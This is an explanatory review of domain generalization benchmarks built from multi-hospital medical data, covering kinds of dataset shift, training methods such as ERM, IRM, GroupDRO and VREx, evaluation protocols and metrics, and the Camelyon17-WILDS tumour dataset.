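# Domain generalization benchmarks built from multi-hospital medical data

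## How a model is tested on hospitals it has never seen

Domain generalization is the problem of training a model on data from several sources so that it works on a source it was not trained on. In medicine, the source, or domain, is usually a hospital. Developers often build medical models from the records of one or a few hospitals, and scores often drop when other hospitals use the models with different patients, machines and record-keeping.

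A domain generalization benchmark measures how much a model's performance drops at hospitals it has never seen and compares ways of reducing that drop. Its designers collect data from several hospitals, hold out at least one for the final test, and run competing training methods on the rest under the same conditions. The baseline is ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM). It pools the training data, ignores which hospital each case came from, and minimizes the average loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. Many of the rival methods use the hospital labels, and the benchmarks test whether this improves results at the held-out hospitals.

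### Four ways a new hospital can differ

Laboratories stain tissue with dyes before examining it under a microscope, and no two do it in quite the same way. *Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology* (Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues, 2024) attributes the resulting differences in colour to the staining procedure, the quality and strength of the stain, and the slide scanner. Pathologists easily ignore these differences, but a neural network that learned what a tumour looks like in one hospital's colours sometimes fails on slides from another.

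Hospitals also differ in what share of their patients are ill. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered chest X-rays from three American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from an Indiana network. A neural network could tell which images came from Mount Sinai and which from NIH more than 99.9% of the time, so a model could use the hospital to help predict pneumonia. A model that ranked images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH images, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A neural network trained on images from both institutions scored 0.931 on new images from them but 0.815 on Indiana's.

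The link between hospital and pneumonia is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training hospitals but can fail elsewhere. To test whether networks rely on it, Zech's team resampled the data so that the two training sites differed only in their pneumonia rate. When the rates differed widely, the networks scored higher on new images from those two sites but not on images from Indiana.

The same label can mean different things in different places. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, compared the original NIH labels with those that later projects gave to the same images. Agreement on positive cases was generally poor, and for pneumonia it was as low as 10% by the F1 score, where 100% is perfect agreement. They argue that X-ray models generalize poorly more because labels differ between datasets than because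 images do. Some findings, such as an enlarged heart, carried over well between datasets while others did not, which they would not expect if only the images had changed. This evidence is suggestive, but a new scanner might also obscure a faint shadow more than a large heart.

Finally, the disease can look different on an X-ray. Advanced HIV can cause tuberculosis to show fewer cavities in the lung and subtler or more diffuse patterns. The review *Current and Emerging Diagnostic Approaches for Tuberculosis in People Living with HIV* cites a study by Tavaziva and colleagues in which the sensitivity (the share of true cases found) of two detection programs, CAD4TB and qXR, was about 13 percentage points lower in people with HIV. A third program, Lunit, showed no significant drop.

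### The formal version

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets, including one for tumour detection across hospitals. It represents each domain d, in this case a hospital, as a probability distribution P_d(x, y) over inputs x, such as images, and their labels y. The training data come from a mixture of some hospitals' distributions, and the test data come from another mixture. The setting counts as domain generalization when no hospital contributes to both.

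Koh's team typically aims for a low average error on the test hospitals. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) set the stricter goal of finding the model f that minimizes max_d R_d(f), where R_d(f) is the expected loss at hospital d and the maximum is over all possible hospitals. Nobody can compute that maximum, so in practice they too test the model on one unseen hospital.

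Success is never guaranteed. If the new hospital's distribution could be anything at all, the training data would carry no information about it. Every method therefore assumes that something stays constant from hospital to hospital, and the methods disagree about what. Four kinds of shift describe what might change instead:

- Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the mix of inputs. In the strict definition, which *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses, P(y | x) stays the same: the images look different, but the right answer for a given image does not move. Stains and scanners are the standard example.
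- Prior shift is a change in P(y), the share of each label, as with pneumonia at Mount Sinai and NIH.
- Posterior shift is a change in P(y | x), so that the same image receives a different label. Differences in labelling practice cause it.
- Class-conditional shift is a change in P(x | y), what a given disease looks like, as with tuberculosis in people with HIV.

These kinds of shift overlap. P(x, y) equals both P(y | x)P(x) and P(x | y)P(y), so a change in one factor usually changes the others. Suppose a certain shadow is ten times as common in X-rays with pneumonia as in those without, at every hospital. At Mount Sinai, where the pneumonia rate is 34.2%, a patient with the shadow has about an 84% chance of having pneumonia. At the NIH, where the rate is 1.2%, the chance is about 11%. The right prediction for the same image therefore differs between the two hospitals, even though the disease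 looks the same at both and every label is correct.

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, use more clinical terms: prevalence shift for a change in P(y), annotation shift for a change in labelling, and manifestation shift for a change in how a disease appears in the body. They also divide what others treat as a single category, covariate shift, into two. Acquisition shift occurs when a new scanner produces different images of the same anatomy, and population shift occurs when the patients' anatomy differs, for example because they are older or younger.

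The distinctions matter because different shifts need different remedies. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) says that a light recalibration of a model's outputs can often fix a prevalence shift, but only if nothing else has changed. It adds that corrections for scanner differences fail when the real change is in prevalence. Castro's team sees no clear solution to annotation shift other than calibrating the labels or redoing some of them. For example, training a network to be less sensitive to colour will not help if a hospital applies the label "pneumonia" differently.

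Domain generalization is easy to confuse with domain adaptation and ordinary external validation. In domain adaptation, the training method can use data from the test hospital, usually without labels. Ordinary external validation scores one finished model on outside data, whereas a domain generalization benchmark compares training methods under common rules.

### Splits, selection rules and oracles

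The simplest protocol is a fixed split, in which the designers decide once which hospitals supply the training data and which one supplies the test data. Zhang's team used a fixed split for chest X-rays and tested on PadChest, a Spanish dataset, partly because it was the only one from outside the United States. A fixed split takes little compute and makes results easy to compare, but the results depend on the choice of a single test hospital.

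In leave-one-hospital-out testing, each hospital serves once as the test site while a model is trained on the others, and the designers average the results. This makes the score less dependent on any single test hospital. With five hospitals, every method and every setting requires five training runs, and the average can still hide one hospital where the model does badly.

In the harshest protocol, the model trains on data from a single source. Zech's team trained a pneumonia model only on NIH images and obtained an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH images, 0.695 at Mount Sinai and 0.725 in Indiana, though the Indiana result was not significantly lower than the NIH one. Methods that rely on comparing training hospitals can't help here because there is only one.

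Each protocol also needs a model selection rule. Researchers choose the learning rate, the strength of any penalty, when to stop training and other settings by comparing scores on some data. There are three main options for the rule.

One way to select a model is to hold back part of each training hospital's data, combine these parts, and keep the model that scores best on them. This needs no outside data, but it rewards a model for doing well at the hospitals it was trained on. Validating on a separate hospital, used for neither training nor the final test, is closer to the real task but leaves one fewer hospital for training or testing. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) uses a variant in which each training domain serves as the validation domain in turn.

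The last option selects a model using data from the test hospital. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this valid benchmarking, since a real developer would not have that data. They still report the results, but they evaluate each of 20 settings on the test domain only once and do not use the test data to choose when to stop training. The results give a rough idea of how much a better selection rule could improve performance.

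An oracle is a reference model trained on data from the test hospital to show what score is achievable there. Zhang's team uses two oracles. OracleID trains only on the test hospital's training portion, while OracleMerged trains on the training portions of all hospitals together.

An oracle helps show whether a low score at a new hospital comes from the shift or from harder cases. Suppose a model scores 90% on new patients from its training hospitals and 80% at the held-out one. If an oracle reaches 89% there, most of the gap comes from the shift. If the oracle reaches only 81%, the new hospital has harder cases, and we shouldn't expect any training method to recover the ten points. Koh's team gives the same reason for comparing models on the same test data wherever possible. An oracle's score is only an informal ceiling, because OracleID may have few patients to learn from and can exploit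 the test hospital's own spurious correlations.

### What the scores mean

Accuracy is the share of correct answers. It works well when the data is balanced, but it is misleading for rare diseases. In the Indiana data, 1% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, so a model that always answered "no" would be 99% accurate.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one. If two ill patients have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones have 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the ill patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The pneumonia results above are AUROC values.

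A clinic needs a threshold above which it acts, and the right threshold can differ between hospitals even when the model still ranks cases well. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it hides this common failure. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers running Google's mammography system at 12 British sites had to recalibrate the threshold because of a distribution shift.

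The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. It is twice the number of true positives, divided by the sum of twice the true positives, the false positives and the false negatives. If a slide has 10 dividing cells and a model finds 8 of them with 4 false alarms, F1 is 16/(16 + 4 + 2), or 0.73. Unlike AUROC, F1 changes with prevalence. A model that catches 80% of the ill and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy has an F1 of 0.86 where half the patients are ill and 0.24 where 1% are, so F1 scores from two hospitals are hard to compare directly.

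Dice applies the same formula to outlines, counted in pixels. If a model marks 100 pixels as prostate, an expert marks 120, and 88 are marked by both, Dice is 2 × 88 / (100 + 120), or 0.80.

### DomainBed and the strength of ordinary training

By 2020 new domain generalization methods were appearing every year, but their inventors tested them on different datasets with different selection rules, or did not describe how they chose their settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, then at Facebook AI Research, built a test suite called DomainBed to compare methods under the same conditions. They tested ordinary training and eight domain generalization methods on seven non-medical image datasets, which contained handwritten digits in altered colours or at various angles, objects in photographs and sketches, and animals photographed by wildlife cameras. Every method got the same search over 20 random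 settings for each test domain. They repeated the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

Ordinary training performed about as well as the best special methods. When settings were chosen using pooled validation data, it averaged 67.0% accuracy on unseen domains, while the special methods ranged from 65.5% to 67.2%. Under the other two selection rules, the best special method led by 0.9 and 0.5 points, but changing the rule shifted the averages by more than that. Ordinary training also beat the best previously published average on all four datasets where the researchers made that comparison. On a collection of household and office objects, for instance, it scored 67.5% against 65.5%. The researchers suspect that a larger network, strong augmentation (random changes to the training images) and careful tuning explain this. If so, some of the progress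 reported in earlier papers came from comparisons with weak baselines.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledged that the finding might not hold on other problems, where a specialized method with the same advantages could still win. They also doubted that their own datasets were realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect cartoons to train on. They suggested more realistic tests, including medical imaging in different hospitals.

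Six years later, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video with sound. They compared ordinary training with eight special methods on six datasets, again none of them medical, and trained 7,402 networks. They call the gains over ordinary training marginal. That fits their sentiment analysis results, where the best method scored 66.6% and ordinary training 65.6%, but not their tests on faulty motors, where the scores were 78.2% and 69.9%. Inconsistency is the bigger weakness, since the method that did best on kitchen videos with sound, five points ahead of ordinary training, came last on the motors. The oracle scored 99.9% on the motors, more than 20 points above the best method.

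Dong's team also tested large pretrained models without training them on the task. One of them, CLIP, scored 91% on a dataset where people, animals and cartoon figures perform the same actions. The oracle scored 93%, and the best special method on video and sound scored 71%. On the kitchen videos, CLIP scored 33%, compared with 60% for ordinary training.

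## The training methods that the benchmarks compare

Most methods in these benchmarks train the same kind of network and change either the quantity that training minimizes or the training images. The network consists of a feature extractor, φ, which turns an image or a patient's record into a list of numbers called features, and a classifier, w, which turns the features into a prediction.

### Ordinary training

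Ordinary training (ERM) looks for the φ and w that minimize the average loss ℓ over all n training cases:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(w(φ(x_i)), y_i)

Large hospitals dominate the average loss because every case counts equally. Suppose one hospital supplies 9,000 X-rays with an average loss of 0.2 and another supplies 1,000 with an average loss of 0.6. The pooled loss is 0.24. Cutting the loss by 0.1 at the large hospital lowers the pooled loss by 0.09, while the same cut at the small one lowers it by only 0.01.

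ERM assumes that whatever predicts the disease in the pooled data will also predict it at the new hospital. If a tumour's shape and a laboratory's dye both predict the disease there, the model can use both. Pooling still gives some protection against relying on the dye, because dark staining predicts little in the pooled data if it goes with tumours at one hospital and with healthy tissue at another.

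The ERM baseline in a benchmark often includes augmentation. In DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained every method, including ERM, with random crops, flips and colour changes, and converted one image in ten to greyscale. They omitted these augmentations only for the two handwritten-digit datasets.

### Matching the features: CORAL and DANN

CORAL adds a penalty for differences between hospitals in the features' means and covariances (how the features vary together). For hospitals a and b, with means μ and covariance matrices C, training minimizes

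average loss + λ(‖μ_a − μ_b‖² + ‖C_a − C_b‖²),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With more hospitals, the penalty covers every pair.

DANN, the domain-adversarial neural network, adds a second classifier, g, trained to predict from the features which hospital an image came from. The feature extractor receives g's gradient with the sign reversed, so it learns features that make g's task harder:

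min over φ and w, max over g: (disease loss) − λ(hospital loss)

If g predicts the hospital no better than chance, the features hold no information about the hospital that g can use. DANN can therefore remove differences between hospitals that CORAL misses because they leave the means and covariances unchanged.

Both methods assume that good features have the same distribution at every hospital, an assumption that fails when prevalence differs. A perfect feature for diagnosing pneumonia would equal 1 for every patient with the disease and 0 for everyone else. Its mean would equal the pneumonia rate, which was far higher at Mount Sinai than at the NIH. CORAL would penalize this difference, and DANN's second classifier could use it to help tell the hospitals apart.

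A variant called class-conditional DANN avoids this problem by matching the features separately for ill and healthy patients. It still assumes that the disease looks the same at every hospital once the feature extractor has processed the image.

### One classifier for every hospital: IRM

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) lets the distribution of features differ between hospitals. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, require instead that one classifier be the best possible at every training hospital. If R_d is the average loss at hospital d, the problem is to

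minimize Σ_d R_d(w∘φ), subject to w minimizing R_d(w′∘φ) over all classifiers w′, for every d.

Solving this directly is hard because every constraint contains its own minimization. The practical version, IRMv1, treats φ as the whole model, multiplies its output by a number w fixed at 1, and minimizes

Σ_d [ R_d(φ) + λ‖∇_w R_d(w·φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

The gradient shows whether scaling the output up or down would lower the loss at that hospital. If it would, the model's predictions are underconfident or overconfident there, and the penalty is positive. The penalty is zero only when w = 1 minimizes the loss at every training hospital.

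Arjovsky's team gives a small example with a cause X₁, an outcome Y and an effect X₂. In a hospital these could be a risk factor, a disease and a treatment that doctors order once they suspect the disease. X₁ has variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other.

The best weight for predicting Y from X₁ alone is 1 in both environments. The best weight for predicting Y from X₂ alone is 0.952 in the first environment and 0.976 in the second. With both inputs, the best weights on X₁ and X₂ are 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. ERM relies heavily on X₂ because X₂ tracks Y closely. IRM's constraint allows only the rule based on X₁, because its weight is the same in both environments. If doctors at a new hospital order the treatment for other reasons, X₂ becomes misleading,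 but the rule based on X₁ still works.

IRM does not penalize the perfect pneumonia feature that CORAL penalizes, because a value of 1 means pneumonia at both hospitals. However, it can penalize a genuine but imperfect sign of disease when prevalence differs between hospitals. The same sign, like the shadow described earlier, can mean a much higher chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai than at the NIH, so no single prediction from it is right for both.

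### Balancing the losses: GroupDRO and VREx

GroupDRO, or group distributionally robust optimization, minimizes the highest loss at any training hospital, max_d R_d. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, do this by giving each group a weight, raising the weights of groups with high losses as training proceeds, and rescaling the weights to add up to 1. The method's guarantee covers any new mixture of the training groups, but not a hospital unlike all of them.

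Variance risk extrapolation (VREx) penalizes unequal losses. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, add β times the variance of the hospitals' losses to the sum of those losses. Using the average loss instead of the sum only changes the scale of β and makes the result easier to compare with ERM:

mean(R_1, …, R_m) + β · Var(R_1, …, R_m)

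If two hospitals of equal size have losses of 0.2 and 0.6, ERM's objective is the average loss, 0.40, and GroupDRO's is the larger loss, 0.60. Each loss is 0.2 from the average, so the variance is 0.04. VREx with β = 1 adds this variance to the average, which gives 0.44.

These totals matter less than the weight each method gives to each hospital's gradient. Under VREx, the weight on hospital d's gradient is 1/m + (2β/m)(R_d − mean). For two hospitals with a mean loss of 0.4, this is 0.5 + β(R_d − 0.4).

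| Method | Objective | Gradient weight, loss 0.2 | Gradient weight, loss 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GroupDRO | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| VREx, β = 1 | 0.44 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| VREx, β = 5 | 0.60 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

In principle, GroupDRO gives no weight to the hospital with the lower loss until its loss becomes the larger one. In practice, the weights change gradually, so that hospital still gets some weight. When β is above 2.5, VREx gives the hospital with the lower loss a negative weight, so training pushes its loss up.

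Krueger's team argues that making a model worse on purpose can be necessary. A model that uses a spurious feature often does best at the hospital where that feature is most reliable. If the model stops using the feature, its loss rises most at that hospital, and the losses across hospitals become more equal.

The team also explains the idea as extrapolation. GroupDRO covers only mixtures of the training hospitals, and in this example no mixture has a loss above 0.6. If the change from the first hospital to the second raises the loss from 0.2 to 0.6, the same change again would raise it to 1.0. If the two losses were equal, this extrapolation would predict no increase. The variance penalty is a simpler substitute for the extrapolation, and *Risk Variance Penalization* (2020) argues that it does not follow from the extrapolation framework. That paper's method, RVP, uses the standard deviation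 instead of the variance, which gives 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60 in the example.

VREx assumes that a good model can do equally well everywhere. Suppose the second hospital's labels contain so many errors that no model can get its loss there below 0.6. VREx can then equalize the losses only by making predictions worse at the first hospital, and GroupDRO concentrates on the second hospital, whose loss it cannot lower. Krueger's team acknowledges this weakness and finds that IRM copes better when some domains are noisier than others.

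Large networks cause a different problem because they can fit every training case perfectly. The loss at every hospital is then close to zero, so there is no worst hospital to improve and no variance to penalize. Sagawa's team saw this in networks trained to recognize hair colour in celebrity photographs. With standard settings, ERM and GroupDRO both scored 41.1% on the worst group. A much stronger penalty on the size of the network's weights prevented a perfect fit, and GroupDRO then scored 86.7% against ERM's 37.8%. But the test contained the same kinds of people as the training data, which makes it easier than a test at a new hospital.

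### Rehearsing the move: MLDG, Fish and ARM

Meta-learning for domain generalization (MLDG) imitates the final test during training. At each step it divides the training hospitals into two groups. F(θ) is the average loss on the first group, where θ stands for all the model's parameters, and G(θ) is the average loss on the second. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Generalize*, set out one step as follows:

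1. Compute the gradient ∇F(θ) on the first group.
2. Take a trial step to θ′ = θ − α∇F(θ), where α is the step size.
3. Measure the loss G(θ′) on the second group, which the trial step did not use.
4. Return to θ and update it to reduce F(θ) + βG(θ − α∇F(θ)), where β sets how much the second group counts.

The next step divides the training domains again. *Sequential Learning for Domain Generalization* (2020) describes a version that picks one training domain at random each time to serve as the unseen domain. MLDG adapts MAML, an earlier method for finding starting parameters that a model can quickly adjust to a new task. *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024) describes the change as transferring knowledge across domains instead of tasks.

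For a small trial step, the second term is approximately

G(θ − α∇F(θ)) ≈ G(θ) − α ∇F(θ)·∇G(θ).

The last product is large when the two gradients point the same way. MLDG therefore lowers the loss on both groups and also favours parameters for which an improvement on one group helps the other. It assumes that moving between training hospitals resembles moving to a new hospital. With three training hospitals, there are only three to choose from when leaving one out, so the rehearsals may not vary much.

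Fish applies this idea directly by subtracting a multiple of the inner products between the hospitals' gradients from the average loss. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient is (1, 3) at one hospital and (1, −1) at another. Reducing the first parameter lowers the loss at both hospitals, but reducing the second lowers it at one and raises it at the other. The inner product is 1 × 1 + 3 × (−1) = −2, and a negative value means that the gradients conflict. ERM uses the average gradient, (1, 1), and so reduces both parameters. Fish favours parameter values where the gradients conflict less.

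Differentiating an inner product takes a lot of computation, so Fish uses an approximation. It copies the model, trains the copy briefly on one hospital after another, and then moves the original partway towards the copy. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (Shi, Seely and colleagues, 2021) tracked the inner products on one artificial dataset and five from WILDS. By the end of training, they were higher under Fish than under ERM on all six, as intended.

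*A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) notes that MLDG and Fish are similar and describes two related methods. AND-mask sets a component of a hospital's gradient to zero if that component has the opposite sign at most other hospitals. Fishr makes the variance of the gradients within each hospital similar across hospitals.

*Adaptive Risk Minimization* (2020) introduced ARM, which trains a model to adapt to each hospital. In one common form, a small extra network summarizes a batch of unlabelled images from a single hospital, and the main network uses the summary to classify each image. The batches come from the training hospitals during training and from the new hospital at test time. A batch from the new hospital could show, for instance, that its slides are unusually pink.

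ARM only partly follows the rules of domain generalization. It uses no test data during training, but its prediction for one patient depends on images from other patients at the same hospital. When ARM beats ERM, this extra information may explain part of the improvement. A hospital with many slides to process could easily supply a batch of images, but a clinic that examines one patient at a time could not.

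### Changing the images

Mixup trains on blends of two images. The version in DomainBed takes images x_a and x_b from two different domains, picks a random proportion λ between 0 and 1, and blends both the images and their labels:

x = λx_a + (1 − λ)x_b and y = λy_a + (1 − λ)y_b

Mixup trains a model on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion. If tumour images are labelled 1 and healthy images 0, a blend of 70% tumour image and 30% healthy image is labelled 0.7. Mixup is based on the assumption that predictions should change smoothly between real images. The blends do not look like real tissue, and they may not resemble the new hospital's images.

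LISA uses a more selective pairing rule. Some pairs have the same label but come from different hospitals. Blending two tumour images, for example, mixes the two hospitals' styles but keeps the label "tumour". Other pairs have different labels but come from the same hospital. Both kinds of pair weaken the link between hospital and label. LISA needs enough cases of each label at different hospitals, which can be a problem for rare diseases.

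Stain augmentation varies the colours of a slide image by modelling the dyes that laboratories use. Most slides are stained with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns much of the rest pink. The brightness of a pixel falls exponentially with the amount of dye, so taking logarithms turns the mixture into a sum that software can separate. The software estimates the colour of each dye and how much of it each pixel contains. It then changes these values at random, perhaps raising the haematoxylin by 10% and lowering the eosin by 5%, and recombines them into a new image. The cells keep their shapes and the label stays the same. Training on many such versions discourages a model from relying on one laboratory's colours.

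Unlike augmentation, stain normalization removes colour variation. The version that Zamanitajeddin and colleagues tested gives every image the dye colours of a single reference image but keeps the amount of dye in each pixel. Anyone who later uses the model must process new images the same way. The team recommends augmentation instead, because normalization adds this step and is sometimes unstable. Augmentation is applied only during training, but it doesn't help unless its random changes roughly cover the colours at the new hospital.

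Both stain methods can be used with ERM and need no hospital labels, but they do not apply to X-rays or blood pressure readings. Zhang and colleagues compared only methods that work on any kind of data, so their comparison of training methods excluded image augmentation. Other kinds of images have their own augmentations, such as random convolutions that alter the texture of prostate scans.

### When invariance should help

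Comparing hospitals can expose a spurious feature only if the feature's relationship to the disease differs between the training hospitals. Suppose 80% of the X-rays with a certain technician's mark show pneumonia at one hospital and 90% do at another. The best prediction from the mark then differs between the two hospitals, so IRM discourages the model from using it. If the figure were 80% at both, the mark would look as reliable as a real sign of disease. Randomly splitting one hospital's patients into two groups would not help, because both groups would follow the same distribution.

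The labels that define the domains therefore matter. If one hospital uses two scanners, the useful comparison may be between scanners rather than between hospitals. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) discusses methods for when the environments are unknown, including ZIN, which learns to divide the cases among environments.

IRM also needs enough training hospitals. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study a simplified setting with unlimited data and the same disease prevalence in every environment. Some features have a fixed link to the label, and d_e unreliable features have a link that varies between environments. For linear models, they prove that IRM finds the right solution if the number of training environments, E, is greater than d_e. If E is d_e or less, another solution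 uses the unreliable features, satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training loss than the right one.

An example with two hospitals and two spurious features shows why. The features are the redness and sharpness of an image, which vary independently and by the same amount at both hospitals. At hospital A, tumour images average 1 for redness and 3 for sharpness, and at hospital B they average 3 and 1. Healthy images have the same averages with a minus sign. Each feature's link to the disease differs between the hospitals, but the sum of the two features averages 4 for tumours and −4 for healthy tissue at both. The sum would therefore count as invariant under IRM. At a third hospital where tumours average −2 and −1, a model that relied on the sum would tend to mistake tumours for healthy tissue and healthy tissue for tumours. Training on a third hospital as well could have revealed that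 the sum is not invariant.

This condition is hard for medical benchmarks to meet. The WILDS tumour dataset has three training hospitals, so the guarantee would cover at most two spurious features. Two dyes that can each vary in shade and strength could already produce four.

Arjovsky's team gave an earlier condition for linear models. With d inputs and learned features that span r dimensions, they require at least d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments, which is 100 when d = 100 and r = 10. They call the result pessimistic and report that two environments were often enough in their experiments. Krueger's team proves a similar result for equal losses, which requires three distinct interventions on every input variable.

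Rosenfeld's team proves that a non-linear model, such as a neural network, can ignore the spurious features on nearly all the training data but behave like ERM on data that look sufficiently different. The IRM penalty of such a model is tiny, so training could hardly distinguish it from the model that IRM is meant to find. If the spurious link reverses at the new hospital, the model gets almost every case wrong. Training on the whole range of possible hospitals would rule this out, but then ERM should do about as well. The team extends its results to VREx and similar methods.

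The proof shows that such a bad solution exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical version of IRM also has problems. It can miss the intended invariance even on very simple problems and perform worse than ERM, and it is extremely fragile when it has only a sample of the data.

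The best-known success for invariance methods is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. During training, colour predicts the label better than shape does, but the link between colour and label reverses in the test. The two training environments differ in how well colour predicts the label, as the theory requires. Krueger's team reports test accuracy of 68.7% for VREx, 66.9% for IRM and 17.1% for ERM, where the best possible score is 75%.

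But the high scores came from settings tuned on the test data. When the team used DomainBed's version of the task and chose settings with data from the training domains, VREx averaged 52.1%, ERM 52.0% and IRM 51.8%. An invariance penalty can therefore remove a spurious feature, but it is hard to choose the penalty's strength without test data.

### Four ways to fail

A low score at a new hospital does not show which part of the model failed. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, split the error into four parts:

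- Training set underfitting is the error that the model makes at the training hospitals.
- Test set inseparability is the extra error that remains at the new hospital even if researchers keep the model's features and fit the best possible classifier to them there.
- Training-test misalignment is the further error that appears when a single classifier must work for the training and new hospitals together.
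- Classifier non-invariance is the rest of the error, which arises because training chose a classifier that does not suit the new hospital, although a better one existed.

Suppose a model's error is 2% at its training hospitals and 20% at a new one. A classifier fitted to its features at the new hospital would have an error of 8% there, and the best shared classifier 11%. The four parts of the error are 2, 6, 3 and 9 percentage points. The last part, almost half the total, comes from the choice of classifier, which IRM aims to improve. CORAL and DANN try to make the hospitals' features more alike, but if φ has discarded the information needed to recognize a tumour, no later classifier can restore it.

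Galstyan's team proves that a model with no training error will also make no errors at a new hospital if, for each label, its features have the same distribution there as at the training hospitals. A penalty can enforce this match only at the training hospitals. On a set of artificially coloured digits, most methods matched the features across training domains but not on unseen ones, where they usually got more than 80% of the cases wrong. One method, which penalizes statistical dependence between features and domain, also matched them on unseen domains when the penalty was the right strength, and its error there was 9%. A stronger penalty destroyed useful features and raised the training error.

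On the WILDS tumour slides, the team found no correlation between how hard it was to identify the hospital from a model's features and how well the model did at hospitals outside the training set. For the better models, the largest part of the error was inseparability, meaning that the features did not fully separate tumours from healthy tissue at the test hospital. Even ERM's features became more alike across hospitals during training, and tumours at the test hospital became harder to separate from healthy tissue.

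The researchers then took a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, froze its feature extractor and trained only the classifier. The error at the test hospital was more than two-thirds lower than with ERM trained from scratch, even though the features still revealed the hospital. This shows that features can work well at a new hospital without being matched across hospitals. Because the frozen network also had the advantage of pretraining, the result does not establish that matching features caused the earlier errors, and the researchers say the causal link is unclear.

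## Camelyon17-WILDS: tumour detection across five Dutch hospitals

The tumour slides in Galstyan's experiments come from Camelyon17-WILDS, part of the WILDS benchmark. The task is to decide whether a small patch of lymph node tissue contains breast cancer that has spread there. Researchers train a model on patches from three Dutch hospitals, choose its settings using a fourth and test it on a fifth. In the first results, which Koh and colleagues published in 2021, models trained the ordinary way scored 93.2% on held-back patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the test hospital. None of the three special methods they tried did better at the test hospital.

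### From 50 slides to 456,000 patches

The slides come from CAMELYON17, an earlier public competition in which entrants assessed how far each patient's cancer had spread. *AdaptMIL* (2026) lists the five sources as Radboud University Medical Center, Canisius-Wilhelmina Hospital, University Medical Center Utrecht, Rijnstate Hospital and a pathology laboratory, Laboratorium Pathologie Oost-Nederland. The released patches identify each source only by number, and *Evidence Field for Histopathology* (Siddique, Siddique and colleagues, 2026) notes that no authenticated list links the numbers to the names.

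The competition included 1,000 slides, but only 50 of them, ten per hospital, had tumour outlines drawn by pathologists. Its training and test sets both covered all five hospitals, so it did not measure how well models perform on slides from a new hospital. Koh's team split the 50 outlined slides by hospital instead.

A scanned slide measures roughly 10,000 by 20,000 pixels, which is too large for a neural network to handle easily. The team shrank each slide to a quarter of its width and height and cut it into 96×96-pixel patches, each a little under a tenth of a millimetre across. The patches start 32 pixels apart, so neighbouring patches overlap, but their central 32×32 regions do not.

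Only the central region determines a patch's label, so a patch labelled normal can still show tumour near its edge. A patch counts as tumour if at least one pixel in the central region lies inside a pathologist's tumour outline. It counts as normal if that region contains no tumour and at least 20% of it is tissue rather than empty background. The team discarded patches that met neither condition.

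Tumour patches are usually a small minority, so the team kept nearly all of them and drew normal patches at random until each hospital had equal numbers of both in every split. Plain accuracy is therefore a reasonable measure. The result is 455,954 patches:

| Split | Hospitals | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3 | 30 | 302,436 |
| In-distribution validation | the same 3 | the same 30 | 33,560 |
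| Validation hospital | 1 | 10 | 34,904 |
| Test hospital | 1 | 10 | 85,054 |

Koh's team chose the test hospital because its patches looked the most different from the rest. This makes the test demanding, so the 70.3% result does not estimate how ordinary training would do at a typical new hospital.

The number of patches also makes the test look larger than it is. Siddique and colleagues report that the 85,054 test patches come from nine patients and the 34,904 validation patches from eight. Slides with large tumours supply more patches than slides with small ones, so a few patients can strongly affect the score.

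### What balancing leaves for an invariance penalty

Half the patches at every hospital show tumour. This balancing removes the shortcut that Zech's team found in pneumonia X-rays, because ranking patches by their hospital's tumour rate would give an AUROC of only 0.5. It also means that CORAL no longer penalizes a perfect tumour feature.

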